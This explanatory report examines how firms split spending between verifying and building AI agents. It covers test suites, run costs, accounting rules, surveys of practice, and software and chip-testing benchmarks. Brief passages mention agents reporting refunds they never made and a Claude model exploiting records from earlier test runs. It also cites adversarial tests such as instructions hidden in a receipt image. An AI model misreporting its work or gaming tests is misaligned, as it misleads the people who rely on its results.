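# How Organisations Decide How Much to Spend Verifying AI Agents Versus Building Them

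## What verifying an AI agent involves and what it costs

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes several steps and uses tools to carry out a task. A chatbot can tell a customer what a shop's refund policy is, while a refund agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the policy, sends the money back through the payment system and writes to confirm. Verification is all the work an organisation does, before and after release, to find out whether an agent behaves acceptably. The verification budget is the money and staff time this work takes. The organisation could instead spend them on building, which would give the refund agent more tools, more languages or authority over larger sums.

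The basic unit of testing is the run, which is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. An evaluation suite is a fixed set of test tasks with a way of scoring each run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a task in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. To pass, the agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. The test checks the shop's records to see whether the refund went through, because an agent can report a refund it never made. A model judge, which is an AI model that scores the runs of another model or agent, then grades whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

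### Why agents cost more to verify than ordinary software

A conventional program that calculates a refund gives the same total for the same order every time. Once it passes a test, it will normally keep passing until somebody changes the code, and rerunning the test costs almost nothing. An agent can handle the same message correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so Anthropic recommends running each task several times, and each run costs money.

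Errors also build up over the steps of a run. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and needs twenty steps, it completes all twenty without a mistake in about 82% of runs (0.99²⁰). This calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and repair their own mistakes. Because errors can build up in this way, testers have to check the steps an agent takes as well as its result. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) searched the logs of agents working on standard test sets and found agents paying for flights with the wrong credit card, a kind of behaviour that rarely lowers benchmark scores.

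Verifying an agent also requires deciding what counts as correct. Code either compiles and passes its tests or it doesn't, but *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 20 teams running agents, found such clear checks to be rare. One team, whose agent handles insurance approvals, learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the experts who judge commercial agents change their standards over time. The refund agent falls in between. A database query settles whether the money moved, but two experienced supervisors may disagree about whether a late claim for a broken vase deserved an exception. Anthropic describes a Claude model that "failed" an airline booking test because it had found a policy loophole that served the customer better than the expected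 answer, and a person had to read the run to discover that the score was wrong.

Finally, most firms rent the underlying model from a supplier, and the supplier can change it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without notice and without changing the address firms use to reach it. Announced upgrades can also cause trouble. One team told Pan and colleagues that it had to keep older models running beside newer ones because the newer ones broke its agent's workflow. Changes to outside libraries cause a milder version of this problem in ordinary software, because a firm can usually keep its own copy of an old library but can't keep a copy of a rented model. A firm may therefore need to retest a refund agent even when it hasn't changed the agent itself.

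### What the budget buys

The budget for the refund agent has eight lines: test tasks, an isolated test environment, runs, scoring, adversarial testing, human review, monitoring, and retesting after changes.

Test tasks have to be written by people who know the work. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, each clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Some should be requests that the agent ought to refuse, because an agent that pays everybody would score well on a suite of only valid claims. The work is slow in specialised fields, and two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling data. Barber and Denain, who gathered evidence from 18 people in the trade for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that AI laboratories pay $200 to $2,000 per task, mostly for tasks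 used to train models. A shop whose own refund staff write simple test cases will probably pay near the bottom of that range or less.

The isolated environment is a copy of the order and payment systems, where the agent can issue refunds without moving real money. Each run must start from a clean copy, because in some of Anthropic's internal tests Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records left by earlier runs. Barber and Denain put the cost of a website replica at about $20,000, and that of a faithful replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack at around $300,000.

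The cost of running an agent on test tasks is mainly model fees. Scoring can be cheap when a few lines of code check the database, but such checks reject valid answers that their writer did not foresee. AI models used as judges handle varied answers better but cost more, and experts have to score a sample of the same runs to check whether the judge agrees with them. Scoring can also be badly wrong, which could lead a firm to spend months improving an agent that already works. A Claude model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. After an Anthropic researcher corrected faults in the grading and the tasks, and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%.

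Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the agent misbehave. A tester might pose as a store manager who demands an exception, or hide an instruction to the agent in the image of a receipt. A second AI model can play a hostile customer over a long conversation, which is cheaper than paying a person, but somebody still has to think of the attacks and read the transcripts.

In human review, a person checks an agent's output or proposed action before it takes effect. For instance, a clerk might approve each refund before the money leaves. Firms can choose to review only some outputs. In some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, a model judge rates its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses plus a random sample of the rest. Monitoring means checking an agent's behaviour in live use. It covers situations that no test writer imagined, but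 it finds failures only after they have reached a customer. A failure that passes every check and reaches a user or a live system is called an escaped failure.

The last line, retesting, repeats much of the other work whenever the prompt, the tools or the model changes. In Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, the main purpose of a test suite is to give confidence that a change did not make the agent worse.

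### One-off costs, costs per run and costs per release

These costs increase in different ways as an agent grows. Writing the tasks, building the environment and setting up the scoring are mostly one-off costs, although tasks become outdated when the refund policy changes. Model fees rise with every run. Each release requires another round of runs, and engineers and refund staff have to spend hours reading the failures.

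Published figures for the cost of a run come mostly from research benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, as $715 to $935 for three leading models in June 2026, or $1.43 to $1.87 a run. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 a run. For eight benchmarks from the same project, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 for testing one agent. Costs can differ widely between models. One pass through GAIA, a set of 165 research questions, cost between $122 and $1,305 for the three models in *EarlyEval*.

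Suppose the refund firm writes 100 test tasks at $400 each, for a total of $40,000. It attempts each task three times per test round, at $1.84 a run, so a round costs $552. If it changes the prompt, the tools or the model twenty times in a year and retests each time, the runs cost about $11,000. On these assumptions, writing the tasks costs nearly four times as much as running them. Longer tasks, a more expensive model or daily changes would reverse that.

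Fees are also the easier part to cut. Two techniques reduce them, though neither makes it cheaper to write a good task. Shi and colleagues trained a small program to predict from an agent's behaviour whether a run would succeed, and to stop the run once the prediction was fairly certain. On SWE-bench Verified, this removed 26% of the steps and shifted each agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. Testing on only some of the tasks saves more. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), running a fifth of the same benchmark cost $41 to $80, compared with about $225 for all of it. The range is wide because some selection methods pick longer, more expensive tasks.

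The cost of human review and monitoring, by contrast, grows with the number of customers. If the agent proposes 1,000 refunds a week and a clerk takes three minutes to review each one, approval takes 50 hours a week. At $20 an hour, that comes to $52,000 a year, which is more than the test suite and all its runs cost.

Developers disagree about when the one-off spending should begin. Anthropic advises writing tests early, partly because writing them makes a team decide what counts as success. Google, writing about coding agents, considers formal evaluation pointless until the agent can do routine work on its own code, and recommends relying on instinct and daily use before then. The refund agent's builders have more reason to start early, because they don't request the refunds themselves and so can't rely as much on daily use.

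### How the same spending becomes building or verifying

The share of a budget that goes on verification depends on how the organisation classifies its costs. The ledger below sorts invented first-year figures for the refund agent in two ways, both of which a finance department could defend.

| Spending | Amount | Narrow sorting | Broad sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and link to the payment system | $200,000 | Building | Building |
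| Test copy of the shop's systems | $20,000 | Building | Verifying |
| 100 test tasks | $40,000 | Verifying | Verifying |
| Test runs after each change | $11,000 | Building | Verifying |
| Engineers reading failed runs and correcting the agent | $60,000 | Building | Verifying |
| Clerks approving refunds | $52,000 | Running cost | Verifying |
| Monitoring | $20,000 | Running cost | Verifying |
| Share spent on verifying | | $40,000 of $331,000 (12%) | $203,000 of $403,000 (50%) |

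The firm has done the same work in both columns. The row for engineers is the hardest to classify, because the same person reads a failed run, which is verification, and rewrites the prompt, which is building, in one afternoon, and few time sheets separate the two. The test copy is also ambiguous, because AI laboratories buy simulated environments like it both to train models and to test them. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that they often don't know which use a customer has in mind.

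Company accounts don't clearly separate spending on verification from spending on building. FASB (2025), an update to US accounting rules on software that a firm develops for its own use, lists testing alongside coding among the costs that a firm may capitalise, that is, record as an asset and spread over several years. The accounting firm KPMG notes that the update didn't change this list. For software with unproven functions, capitalisation can begin only after coding and testing have removed the uncertainty, and it stops once substantial testing is complete. Maintenance is an immediate expense. A firm could therefore book the same refund test as an expense during early trials, as part of an asset during later development, and as an expense again after a bug fix. The update applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, according to Crowe's *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software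 Cost Guidance*.

An example in Deloitte's *Accounting for Costs Incurred in the Application of Agile Software Development* shows how little of the cost of verification appears separately in company accounts. Its imaginary company splits a few weeks of work into 20% planning, 60% development and 20% maintenance, with no category for testing, and capitalises the development share.

British tax guidance, as summarised in OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), counts testing as research and development if it is meant to feed back into the design, but not if it merely confirms that the product works. The OECD also cites Amazon, which declined to separate research and development in its financial reports because, it said, any line between that work and maintenance would be imprecise.

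For this reason, a published ratio is usable only if its source lists the costs included in both the numerator and the denominator. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) repeats a figure from another source, that evaluation suites can easily take 10% to 15% of an organisation's production budget for language models. The denominator is the bill for models in live use. On that measure, the refund firm would count its $11,000 of test runs but not the $40,000 for writing tasks or the $52,000 for clerks.

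### Who decides

Several departments share the costs of verification and the decision about how much to spend. Product managers usually set the release date and the features, which determine how much time is left for testing. Engineers choose the test suite and pay for the runs. In most of the 27 AI product companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed, developers test as a side task, so in practice they decide how much testing to do. Anthropic found it most effective for its own products to have a dedicated team own the testing infrastructure while product teams and subject experts write most of the test tasks.

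Risk and compliance staff, where a firm has them, can require a minimum level of checking, such as a clerk's approval for every refund over a certain sum. They seldom pay for it, since the clerk's wages come out of the customer service budget. When the firm buys its agent, purchasing staff decide how much evidence to demand from the vendor and whether to pay for an acceptance test, which the buyer runs on its own tasks before paying for or deploying the product. Four people can therefore each decide part of a refund agent's verification budget without anyone adding up the total.

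## Finding a baseline: what companies running agents do now

A firm setting its first verification budget will usually want to know what similar firms spend, but no survey published by December 2026 appears to give a figure, either in money or as a share of the cost of building an agent. Researchers, journalists and software vendors have instead asked firms how they check their agents, who does the checking and which kinds of spending they expect to grow. The answers suggest that most firms rely on people to review outputs and do little formal testing.

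Most of this evidence comes from four sources. Besides their 20 interviews, Pan and colleagues surveyed people working on 86 agents that had reached at least a pilot. Lu and colleagues questioned 27 companies that sell AI products. LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring agents, ran a larger survey, *State of Agent Engineering*. *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers the first of three monthly surveys that VentureBeat, a technology news site, ran in summer 2026.

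| Survey | Dates | Who answered | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | April to November 2025 | 20 teams in interviews; builders of 86 deployed agents in the survey | Recruited partly through the researchers' own networks; some questions drew only about 30 answers |
| LangChain | 18 November to 2 December 2025 | 1,340 people, 63% of them in technology and 49% in firms with under 100 staff | Open to anyone; the company sells evaluation tools |
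| Lu and colleagues | December 2025 to January 2026 | 27 of 50 invited companies, all linked to a startup accelerator | Very small; mostly young firms |
| VentureBeat | June, July and August 2026 | 157 people in June and 140 in August | Respondents chose to take part, and each month's group was different |

None of these is a random sample of firms that run agents. People who answer a public survey about agent engineering probably take testing more seriously than average, and Pan and colleagues left out agents that never reached a pilot. Both facts would make normal practice look more careful than it is. Lu and colleagues' survey could make it look less careful, because firms that struggle with testing had more reason to reply to researchers who were developing a way to build tests.

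### People do most of the checking

Of the 31 people who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate a deployed agent, 74% said that experts, operators or users check whether its output is correct. Model judges came next at 52%, followed by fixed rules at 42%. Respondents could tick several methods, so the 74% includes every team that uses people at all, although the paper's abstract describes these teams as depending primarily on human evaluation. With only 31 respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%, even if the sample had been random. LangChain found a similar order in its much larger sample, where 60% of firms that evaluate their agents use people and 53% use model judges.

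These percentages count people who score test runs together with people who approve live output, although the cost of approving live output grows with the number of customers. Pan and colleagues found both kinds of review. Their interviewees described model fees as negligible next to the cost of the experts the agents assist, such as medical staff and senior engineers. When the same experts check the agent's work, their time is likely to be the largest verification cost, even though it may never appear in the project's budget.

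Firms also limit how far an agent can get before a person checks it. Of the 60 agents for which Pan and colleagues had an answer, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. A refund agent that reads the message, looks up the order, checks the policy and then waits for a clerk has taken three steps. Interviewed teams said they set these limits deliberately. Six of the 20 teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One of these agents diagnoses faults in live computer systems and writes a report, but an engineer makes the repair. About half the surveyed agents served the firm's own employees, where a mistake usually does less harm and an expert is close by.

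The limits partly explain how these firms manage with so little formal testing. A firm that copies their testing but gives its agent more freedom would lose some of the protection those limits provide.

This part of the baseline may already be out of date. In a survey presented at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for people who build AI software, the share of agent builders who let their agents write or change data rose from 52% to 89% in a year. The exact size of the change is doubtful, because the presenter thought another of the survey's results, that 95% of respondents used agents, seemed high. But read-only agents were probably much less typical in 2026 than when Pan and colleagues did their interviews.

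### Few firms have a full evaluation suite

Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B testing (giving different users different versions of the agent and comparing the results). Of the other five, one built a set from scratch with answers labelled by experts, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as old test cases, logs and support tickets.

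Cost was one obstacle. The two teams that needed months to collect and label data were building agents for insurance approvals and for diagnosing computer failures, and neither could find suitable public examples. Another team considered a standard test set infeasible because it builds communication agents for many clients, each with its own tools and local ways of speaking. It tested on live users instead, which saves the work of writing tasks but exposes customers to the agents' failures.

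LangChain gives a much higher figure: 52.4% of organisations run what it calls offline evaluations, meaning tests on a fixed set of examples before release. Some of the gap between 25% and 52% comes from the different samples, but the definition of a test set matters at least as much. Lu and colleagues asked firms to place themselves on a scale of five levels, and the answers show how much depends on where one draws the line:

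- Seven of the 27 firms had no explicit criteria for judging their product.
- Nine relied on a few hand-picked examples that somebody inspected.
- Three had structured test data with automatic scoring.
- Six had reached the top level, at which A/B tests on live users feed back into development.

A third of the firms did proper testing if only the top two levels count, and two thirds did if testing with a handful of examples also counts. A manager could therefore use these figures to argue either that competitors test a lot or that they hardly test at all.

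The share of firms that do not evaluate their agents depends less on such definitions. In LangChain's survey, it was 29.5% of all respondents and 22.8% of those with agents in live use. The true share across all firms is probably higher, because the respondents volunteered for a survey by a company that sells evaluation tools.

### Developers test in between other work

In Lu and colleagues' survey of 27 companies, developers did the testing as a side task at 19 (70.4%). Five companies (18.5%) had dedicated testers, and the remaining three waited for users to report problems after release. Most of these companies therefore don't set a verification budget in advance. What they spend depends on how much time developers give to testing, which will tend to shrink when a deadline approaches.

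When Lu and colleagues asked whether firms were confident that a new version was better after changing the model or the prompt, 17 of the 27 (63%) reported low confidence, two reported none, and seven were highly confident. The survey can't establish whether better testing would have made the others confident too. As the paper reports them, the answers paired high confidence with having an established evaluation system and low confidence with lacking one, so a firm with good tests and little faith in them had no obvious answer to choose. Most of the companies were also at an early stage. Only six had scaled up their product, and a bank or an insurer may organise its testing quite differently.

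Low confidence adds engineering work when the underlying model changes. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model inside a live AI system while keeping the rest of the application. Of those, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% needed more than a month. Only 13% found the swap almost effortless.

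Those weeks include repairs as well as testing, but they show that model fees are a poor guide to the cost of retesting. If a model change takes an engineer at the refund firm six weeks, and the engineer earns $150,000 a year, the change costs about $17,000 in wages, which is more than the $11,000 the firm spends on test runs in a year.

Some companies in Marshall's account gave up on the new model and went back to the old one. The number of such rollbacks is hard to interpret without knowing how closely a firm watches its agents. A firm with good monitoring will notice more failures and withdraw more agents than one that never looks. A rollback can also be planned and do little harm, for instance if the firm tried the new version on 1% of its customers first. A high rate might therefore reflect careless testing before release or close monitoring afterwards. Vendors sometimes present rollbacks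 as a sign that firms test too little, and those that sell the remedy have a reason to prefer that explanation.

### Many firms record what agents do, but fewer check it

In LangChain's survey, 89% of organisations had some form of observability, meaning they recorded what their agents did so that engineers could inspect it later. Only 62% had detailed records of each step and tool call. Among firms with agents in live use, the figures were 94% and 71.5%.

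Keeping records costs less than judging them, and the 89% doesn't measure how many firms know whether their agents are right. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer $90 for a vase that was never broken. The request completes quickly and without an error, so every technical measure looks healthy. In its June survey, VentureBeat asked firms what kind of problem their live monitoring was built to find. About half (51%) tracked only whether the agent was working, for example its speed, cost and errors, and 23% ran automatic checks on whether its answers were correct. LangChain found that a higher share evaluated live behaviour, at 37.3% of all respondents and 44.8% of those with agents in live use.

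Later evidence points the same way. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reported a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages, while 56% couldn't measure the quality of the agents' output. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) found that fewer than one in three teams were satisfied with their observability and evaluation tools. Cleanlab sells such tools and gains from the dissatisfaction, but its result is consistent with surveys by organisations that don't.

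A budget line labelled "monitoring" may pay only for storing logs, so a firm comparing itself with others should ask what share of live runs a person or a model judge examines.

### Agents that passed their tests and failed anyway

Half of the respondents to VentureBeat's June survey said that, in the past year, their organisation had released an agent or other AI feature that passed internal evaluations and then failed a customer. A quarter said this had happened more than once. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August figure of 61% for at least one such failure.

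The rise is smaller than it looks, because the two figures have different denominators. June's 50% is a share of all respondents, including the 8% whose organisations ran no evaluations before release and so had nothing for an agent to pass. August's 61% excludes such respondents. Excluding them from June's figure as well raises it to about 54%. The remaining seven-point difference is small enough to come from chance or a different mix of firms.

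Both figures count firms with at least one failure, not how often agents fail. A company with fifty agents is more likely to have had a failure than a company with one, even if it tests each agent better. The counts also depend on how carefully firms investigate failures. In June, 6% of respondents didn't trace the causes well enough to answer. The surveys do show that passing an internal test is weak evidence on its own that an agent will work. Respondents seem to agree. In June, only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint, at 29%, was that its results match real outcomes poorly.

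VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* covers the July survey, taken one month later. The share of organisations with full trust had apparently nearly tripled, while the share with an escaped failure stayed just under half. The extra trust came mainly from organisations that had not yet had such a failure. Those that had experienced one were less trusting but more likely to be removing human approval. Firms with many agents may have both more failures and more to gain from automation, in which case the failures and the removal of approval would not cause each other.

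### The fall from 75% to 56%

VentureBeat also asked whether firms would let an agent release code or system changes based on automated evaluations, without human approval. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations run autonomous agents either allowed this for some changes or were building towards it within a year. By August, that share had fallen to 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42% over the same month.

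The June report's figure of 66% can't be compared directly with the July and August figures, because it covers all respondents and the later two leave out organisations with no autonomous agents. Those organisations made up 16% of respondents in August. If their share was the same in July, the July figure for all respondents would be about 63%, close to June's, so there would be no rise from June to July. The August figure for all respondents was 47%, so the fall from July to August still needs explaining.

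The rise in firms keeping human approval is unlikely to be due to chance. Plumb describes it as statistically significant, and about 118 people in the August survey worked for organisations with autonomous agents, which gives a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. But a significance test only accounts for luck in drawing people from the same pool. It doesn't show whether a different sort of person chose to answer. VentureBeat recruited a separate group of readers and panel members in August rather than returning to its July respondents.

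Plumb checked one difference between the July and August respondents, the share with the final say over AI purchases, which rose from 44% to 53%. Support for unreviewed changes also fell among these buyers, from 88% to 61%. They were more supportive than respondents as a whole in both months, so their larger share in August should have raised overall support. This difference therefore can't explain the fall, but the groups may have differed in other ways, such as their industries or how many agents they run.

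In the same two surveys, the share of firms using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Large companies rarely adopt software that fast, which suggests that a different set of firms answered in August. That may also explain some of the fall in support for unreviewed changes. Surveying the same firms every few months would show whether support really fell.

The wording of a question can change the answer even more. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) describes a survey by the cloud consultancy Caylent, also published in August, in which 98% of business leaders would let agents change live systems on their own if the right safeguards were in place. Hardly anyone would object to a change with the right safeguards, and "safeguards" could include a person approving the agent's limits. VentureBeat specified the safeguard,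 automated evaluation alone, and asked what firms were doing or building. Its 56% is therefore more useful, though it combines the 32% who already allowed some unreviewed changes with the 24% who only planned to.

### Substitutes for a spending ratio

VentureBeat came closest to asking about budgets when it asked which single investment in reliability or evaluation would grow most over the next year. In August, 30% chose human review, 26% observability in live use, 21% automated evaluation and 11% safety and policy testing. Another 11% expected no increase in their reliability budget.

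| Expected to grow most | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | 26% | 31% | 30% |
| Automated evaluation | 16% | 19% | 21% |

These answers changed little across three separate groups of respondents, which makes them more credible than the figures on trust. They suggest that a firm planning no increase would be unusual, and that few firms expect automated tests to replace reviewers soon. But fast growth doesn't imply a large budget. A company that spends $500,000 on reviewers and $5,000 on tests could plan to double its spending on tests and truthfully name automated evaluation as its fastest-growing item.

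Surveys of staff time come closer to giving a ratio. Galileo's *The State of AI Evaluations in 2026* (2026), based on more than 500 practitioners, reports that teams spending at least 40% of their development time on evaluation had reliability scores 26.7 points higher. Galileo sells evaluation software, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that spending 40% makes an agent more reliable, because well-funded teams may have more time for testing and better engineers. They also don't give the share of time that a typical team spends on evaluation.

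The 40% threshold is also hard to apply, because a firm's share depends on what it counts as evaluation. Suppose the $200,000 the refund firm spends on building is all developers' time. If evaluation means only the $60,000 for reading failed runs and correcting the agent, its share is 23%. If it also includes the $40,000 for writing test tasks and the $20,000 for the test copy of the shop's systems, and these are developers' time too, the share is about 38%. Both shares are below Galileo's threshold, but the second is only slightly below it.

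Other surveys measure things less closely related to verification spending. Inngest's *2026 durable execution benchmark report* (2026) compares the time that 130 engineers spend on reliability in AI and non-AI work, but reliability normally includes keeping servers running, which has little to do with whether an agent's decisions are right. In DataRobot's *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* (2026), 71% said that running agents costs more than building them. Running costs include model fees for serving customers as well as human review and monitoring, and they exclude testing before release. A firm can't use this figure to calculate verification's share of spending, but it is a useful reason to budget for costs after release.

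A firm's own records would give it a better starting point than any of these surveys. The refund firm could ask its engineers and clerks to record for one month how many hours they spend writing tests, reading runs, approving refunds and repairing the agent. It could also count the failures that reached customers. If it repeated this each quarter, it could compare the results using the same definitions. No published survey yet allows it to make such a comparison with other firms.

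## Comparing with software testing and chip design budgets

Surveys of agent builders don't give a spending ratio, but two older industries have published similar figures for years. Large companies report spending about a quarter of their IT budget on software testing, and chip designers spend about half of a project's time on verification. These figures aren't directly comparable, since only the first measures money, and neither comes with good evidence that it is the right amount to spend.

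### A quarter of the IT budget

The software figure comes from the World Quality Report, an annual survey by the consulting firm Capgemini and its subsidiary Sogeti, both of which sell testing services. Executives estimate the percentage of their total IT budget that goes to testing and quality assurance, including staff and tools. *World Quality Report from Capgemini, HP and Sogeti* (Maguire, 2013) gives the 2012 average, and *World Quality Report 2019-20* (Capgemini, 2019) gives the later ones.

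| 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 23% | 26% | 35% | 31% | 26% | 26% | 23% |

The denominator also includes servers, software licences, the helpdesk and other spending unrelated to building or verifying. Suppose two companies each have an IT budget of $10 million and spend $2.5 million of it on testing. The first spends $5 million on servers, licences and support, and $2.5 million on building software. The second spends $2 million on servers, licences and support, and $5.5 million on building. Both would report spending 25% on testing, although the first spends as much on testing as on building and the second spends less than half as much. If the first company then bought another $2.5 million of servers, its testing share would fall to 20% without any change in its testing.

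Capgemini has nevertheless treated the figure as if it showed the balance between building and testing. Its blog post *You get what you pay for* quotes the 2017 edition as calling 25% a reasonable level that balances creating features against validating them. Mark Buenen, who co-wrote that edition, told the trade publication QA Financial that about 25% was correct and sustainable, and that a firm spending close to 35% had an approach to quality that was "out of control". Neither the quoted passage nor the interview gives evidence that firms at 25% had fewer failures or lower total costs than firms at 15% or 35%.

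The figures are also rough. They are executives' estimates, and according to the blog post, the 1,660 people surveyed in 2017 may not have been the same people as the year before, or even as well informed. Respondents have also predicted their budgets poorly. In 2016 they expected testing to take 40% of IT spending by 2019, but respondents to the 2019 survey reported 23%.

Capgemini's *QA budget trends analysis* attributes the peak of 2015 and 2016 partly to firms moving the cost of test data and test environments from their infrastructure budgets to their testing budgets. The refund firm's $20,000 test copy of its systems is one such cost. But according to the survey's 2019-20 edition, it is unclear whether respondents include these costs in their testing budgets.

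### Why the share fell after 2015

Capgemini interprets the fall from 35% to 23% as a sign of efficiency. In its view, firms invested heavily in testing around 2015 and then got more for their money. Automated tests replaced manual work, rented cloud servers replaced permanent test machines, and teams found faults sooner by testing while they wrote the code.

This may be true of many firms, but a share of spending can't show whether testing got cheaper or firms did less of it. Telling the two apart would require counting the failures that reached users in the same years. Some of Capgemini's other findings fit the efficiency account poorly. The 2019-20 edition calls it disappointing that test automation was growing more slowly than expected, and almost two thirds of respondents complained that their applications changed too much between releases for automated tests to keep up. The tester who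 wrote the blog post was not reassured either, and pointed out that the share of testing budgets spent on people had dropped from 31% to 21% in a single year while the risks from faulty software were growing.

A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that firms spent less on testing. In the 2017 survey, the average share had fallen by nine points in two years, but 68% of respondents had seen spending on testing jump over the previous four years. Sogeti (2019) notes this apparent contradiction, but both findings can be right because the average share was 23% four years earlier and 26% in 2017. The 2019 results for carmakers are harder to explain this way. In that industry, 93% of respondents said that testing had taken a growing proportion of effort and cost over the previous three years, while the all-industry average fell by eight points over the same period.

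### How testing lost its budget line

The other explanation for the fall is that firms could no longer see how much they spent on testing. In the early 2010s, many large companies ran a central testing department, often offshore and staffed by people who tested by hand. Its cost was easy to find because it had its own staff and often a separate supplier invoice. Companies then moved to agile development, in which small mixed teams release software in short cycles, and to DevOps, in which the same team builds the software and keeps it running. Developers in these teams write and run tests as part of their ordinary work, so companies record their testing hours as development.

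In *World Quality Report 2019-2020*, Isaacs concluded that the true cost of testing no longer appeared as a separate budget line. Isaacs worked for Micro Focus, a software company that published the survey with Capgemini. The survey estimated that real spending on testing was probably 3–5% higher than respondents reported. If that means percentage points, the 2019 share would be 26% to 28%, and the whole fall since 2017 could be an accounting effect.

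Capgemini's *World Quality Report 2020-21* (2020) had a chapter on budgets. The *World Quality Report 2025-26* (2025), a survey of 2,000 executives, has none, and its executive summary gives no figure for testing's share of IT spending. The summary focuses on AI and attributes to it an average productivity gain of 19% in testing, although a third of firms saw little effect. The report also recommends adding specialist testers to teams that developers and business analysts now dominate. In 2019, Capgemini had welcomed merging testing into development as both cheaper and right in principle.

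Other recent surveys report only the direction of budget changes. QA Financial describes a poll of 208 quality managers by the testing company Planit, in which 38% expected larger budgets over the next year and 14% expected smaller ones.

Most makers of AI agents have never had a separate budget line for testing, because their developers test in between other work. If they were surveyed on what share of their spending goes to verification, they would probably guess.

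### Brooks's rule

The best-known ratio in software is much older. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a rule of thumb for dividing up a schedule: a third for planning, a sixth for coding, a quarter for testing the components and a quarter for testing the complete system. Testing therefore took half the schedule, three times as long as coding. Brooks added that few projects planned for so much testing, but most spent about half their time on it anyway.

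Unlike Capgemini's, this ratio compares verifying with building, but it divides calendar time rather than money. A month of testing takes up the same share of a schedule whether one tester or ten do the work. Brooks based the rule on his own experience of large systems in the 1960s and 1970s and offered it as a warning to managers who left too little time before a delivery date. He didn't compare projects that followed it with projects that didn't.

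### Half of a chip project

Chip designers have a stronger reason than software companies to verify before release. They usually can't fix a fault in a finished chip by sending out a correction. They have to change the design, pay for another round of manufacturing, called a respin, and wait for the new chips. If the first version is good enough to go into production, the industry calls it first-silicon success.

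Since 2010, Wilson Research Group has surveyed chip engineers about verification for the company now called Siemens EDA, which sells verification software and so benefits if chip firms think they verify too little. In *Part 3* of the 2022 survey, Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who writes up the results, explains that he asks several narrower questions rather than how much effort goes into verification, because engineers tend to repeat the 70% figure that so many articles on the subject open with. Foster knows of no credible source for that figure.

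One measure is the share of project time spent on verification. Siemens gives averages of 49% for 2007, from an earlier survey by another firm, and 56% for both 2010 and 2012. Siemens' *Part 8* (2019) reports an average of 53% for 2018, and Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) puts it at roughly half. The share changed little over these two decades, even though chips became far more complex.

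Staff numbers changed much more. Between 2007 and 2014, the number of verification engineers on an average project grew by 12.6% a year and the number of designers by 3.8%. At those rates, verification staff more than doubled in seven years while design staff grew by about 30%. By 2018, projects averaged roughly one verification engineer per designer. Siemens' *Part 8* of the 2022 survey found the same average but reported that five verification engineers per designer was not unusual for processors.

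Designers also spent 49% of their own time on verification in 2022. If a project has one designer and one verification engineer who does nothing but verify, verification takes about 75% of their combined hours. For a processor team with five verification engineers per designer, it takes about 92%. These figures are rough, because the survey counts engineers at the busiest point of a project and some may work on it only briefly. Still, "half" is only one of several defensible answers, because the average project devotes about 50% of its calendar time and headcount to verification, but perhaps 75% of its engineering hours.

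### The same share, but far fewer successes

The share of a chip project spent on verification has stayed fairly steady at about half, but the first-silicon success rate has fallen since 2020, which suggests that spending half is not enough to prevent faulty chips. Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* gives a success rate of 30% to 33% in the surveys from 2010 to 2020, apart from 26% in 2018. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* reports 24% for 2022 and 14% for 2024, and Foster's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, from Siemens, reports 5% for 2026.

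| Survey | Project time spent on verification | First-silicon success |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 56% | 30–33% |
| 2018 | 53% | 26% |
| 2026 | roughly half | 5% |

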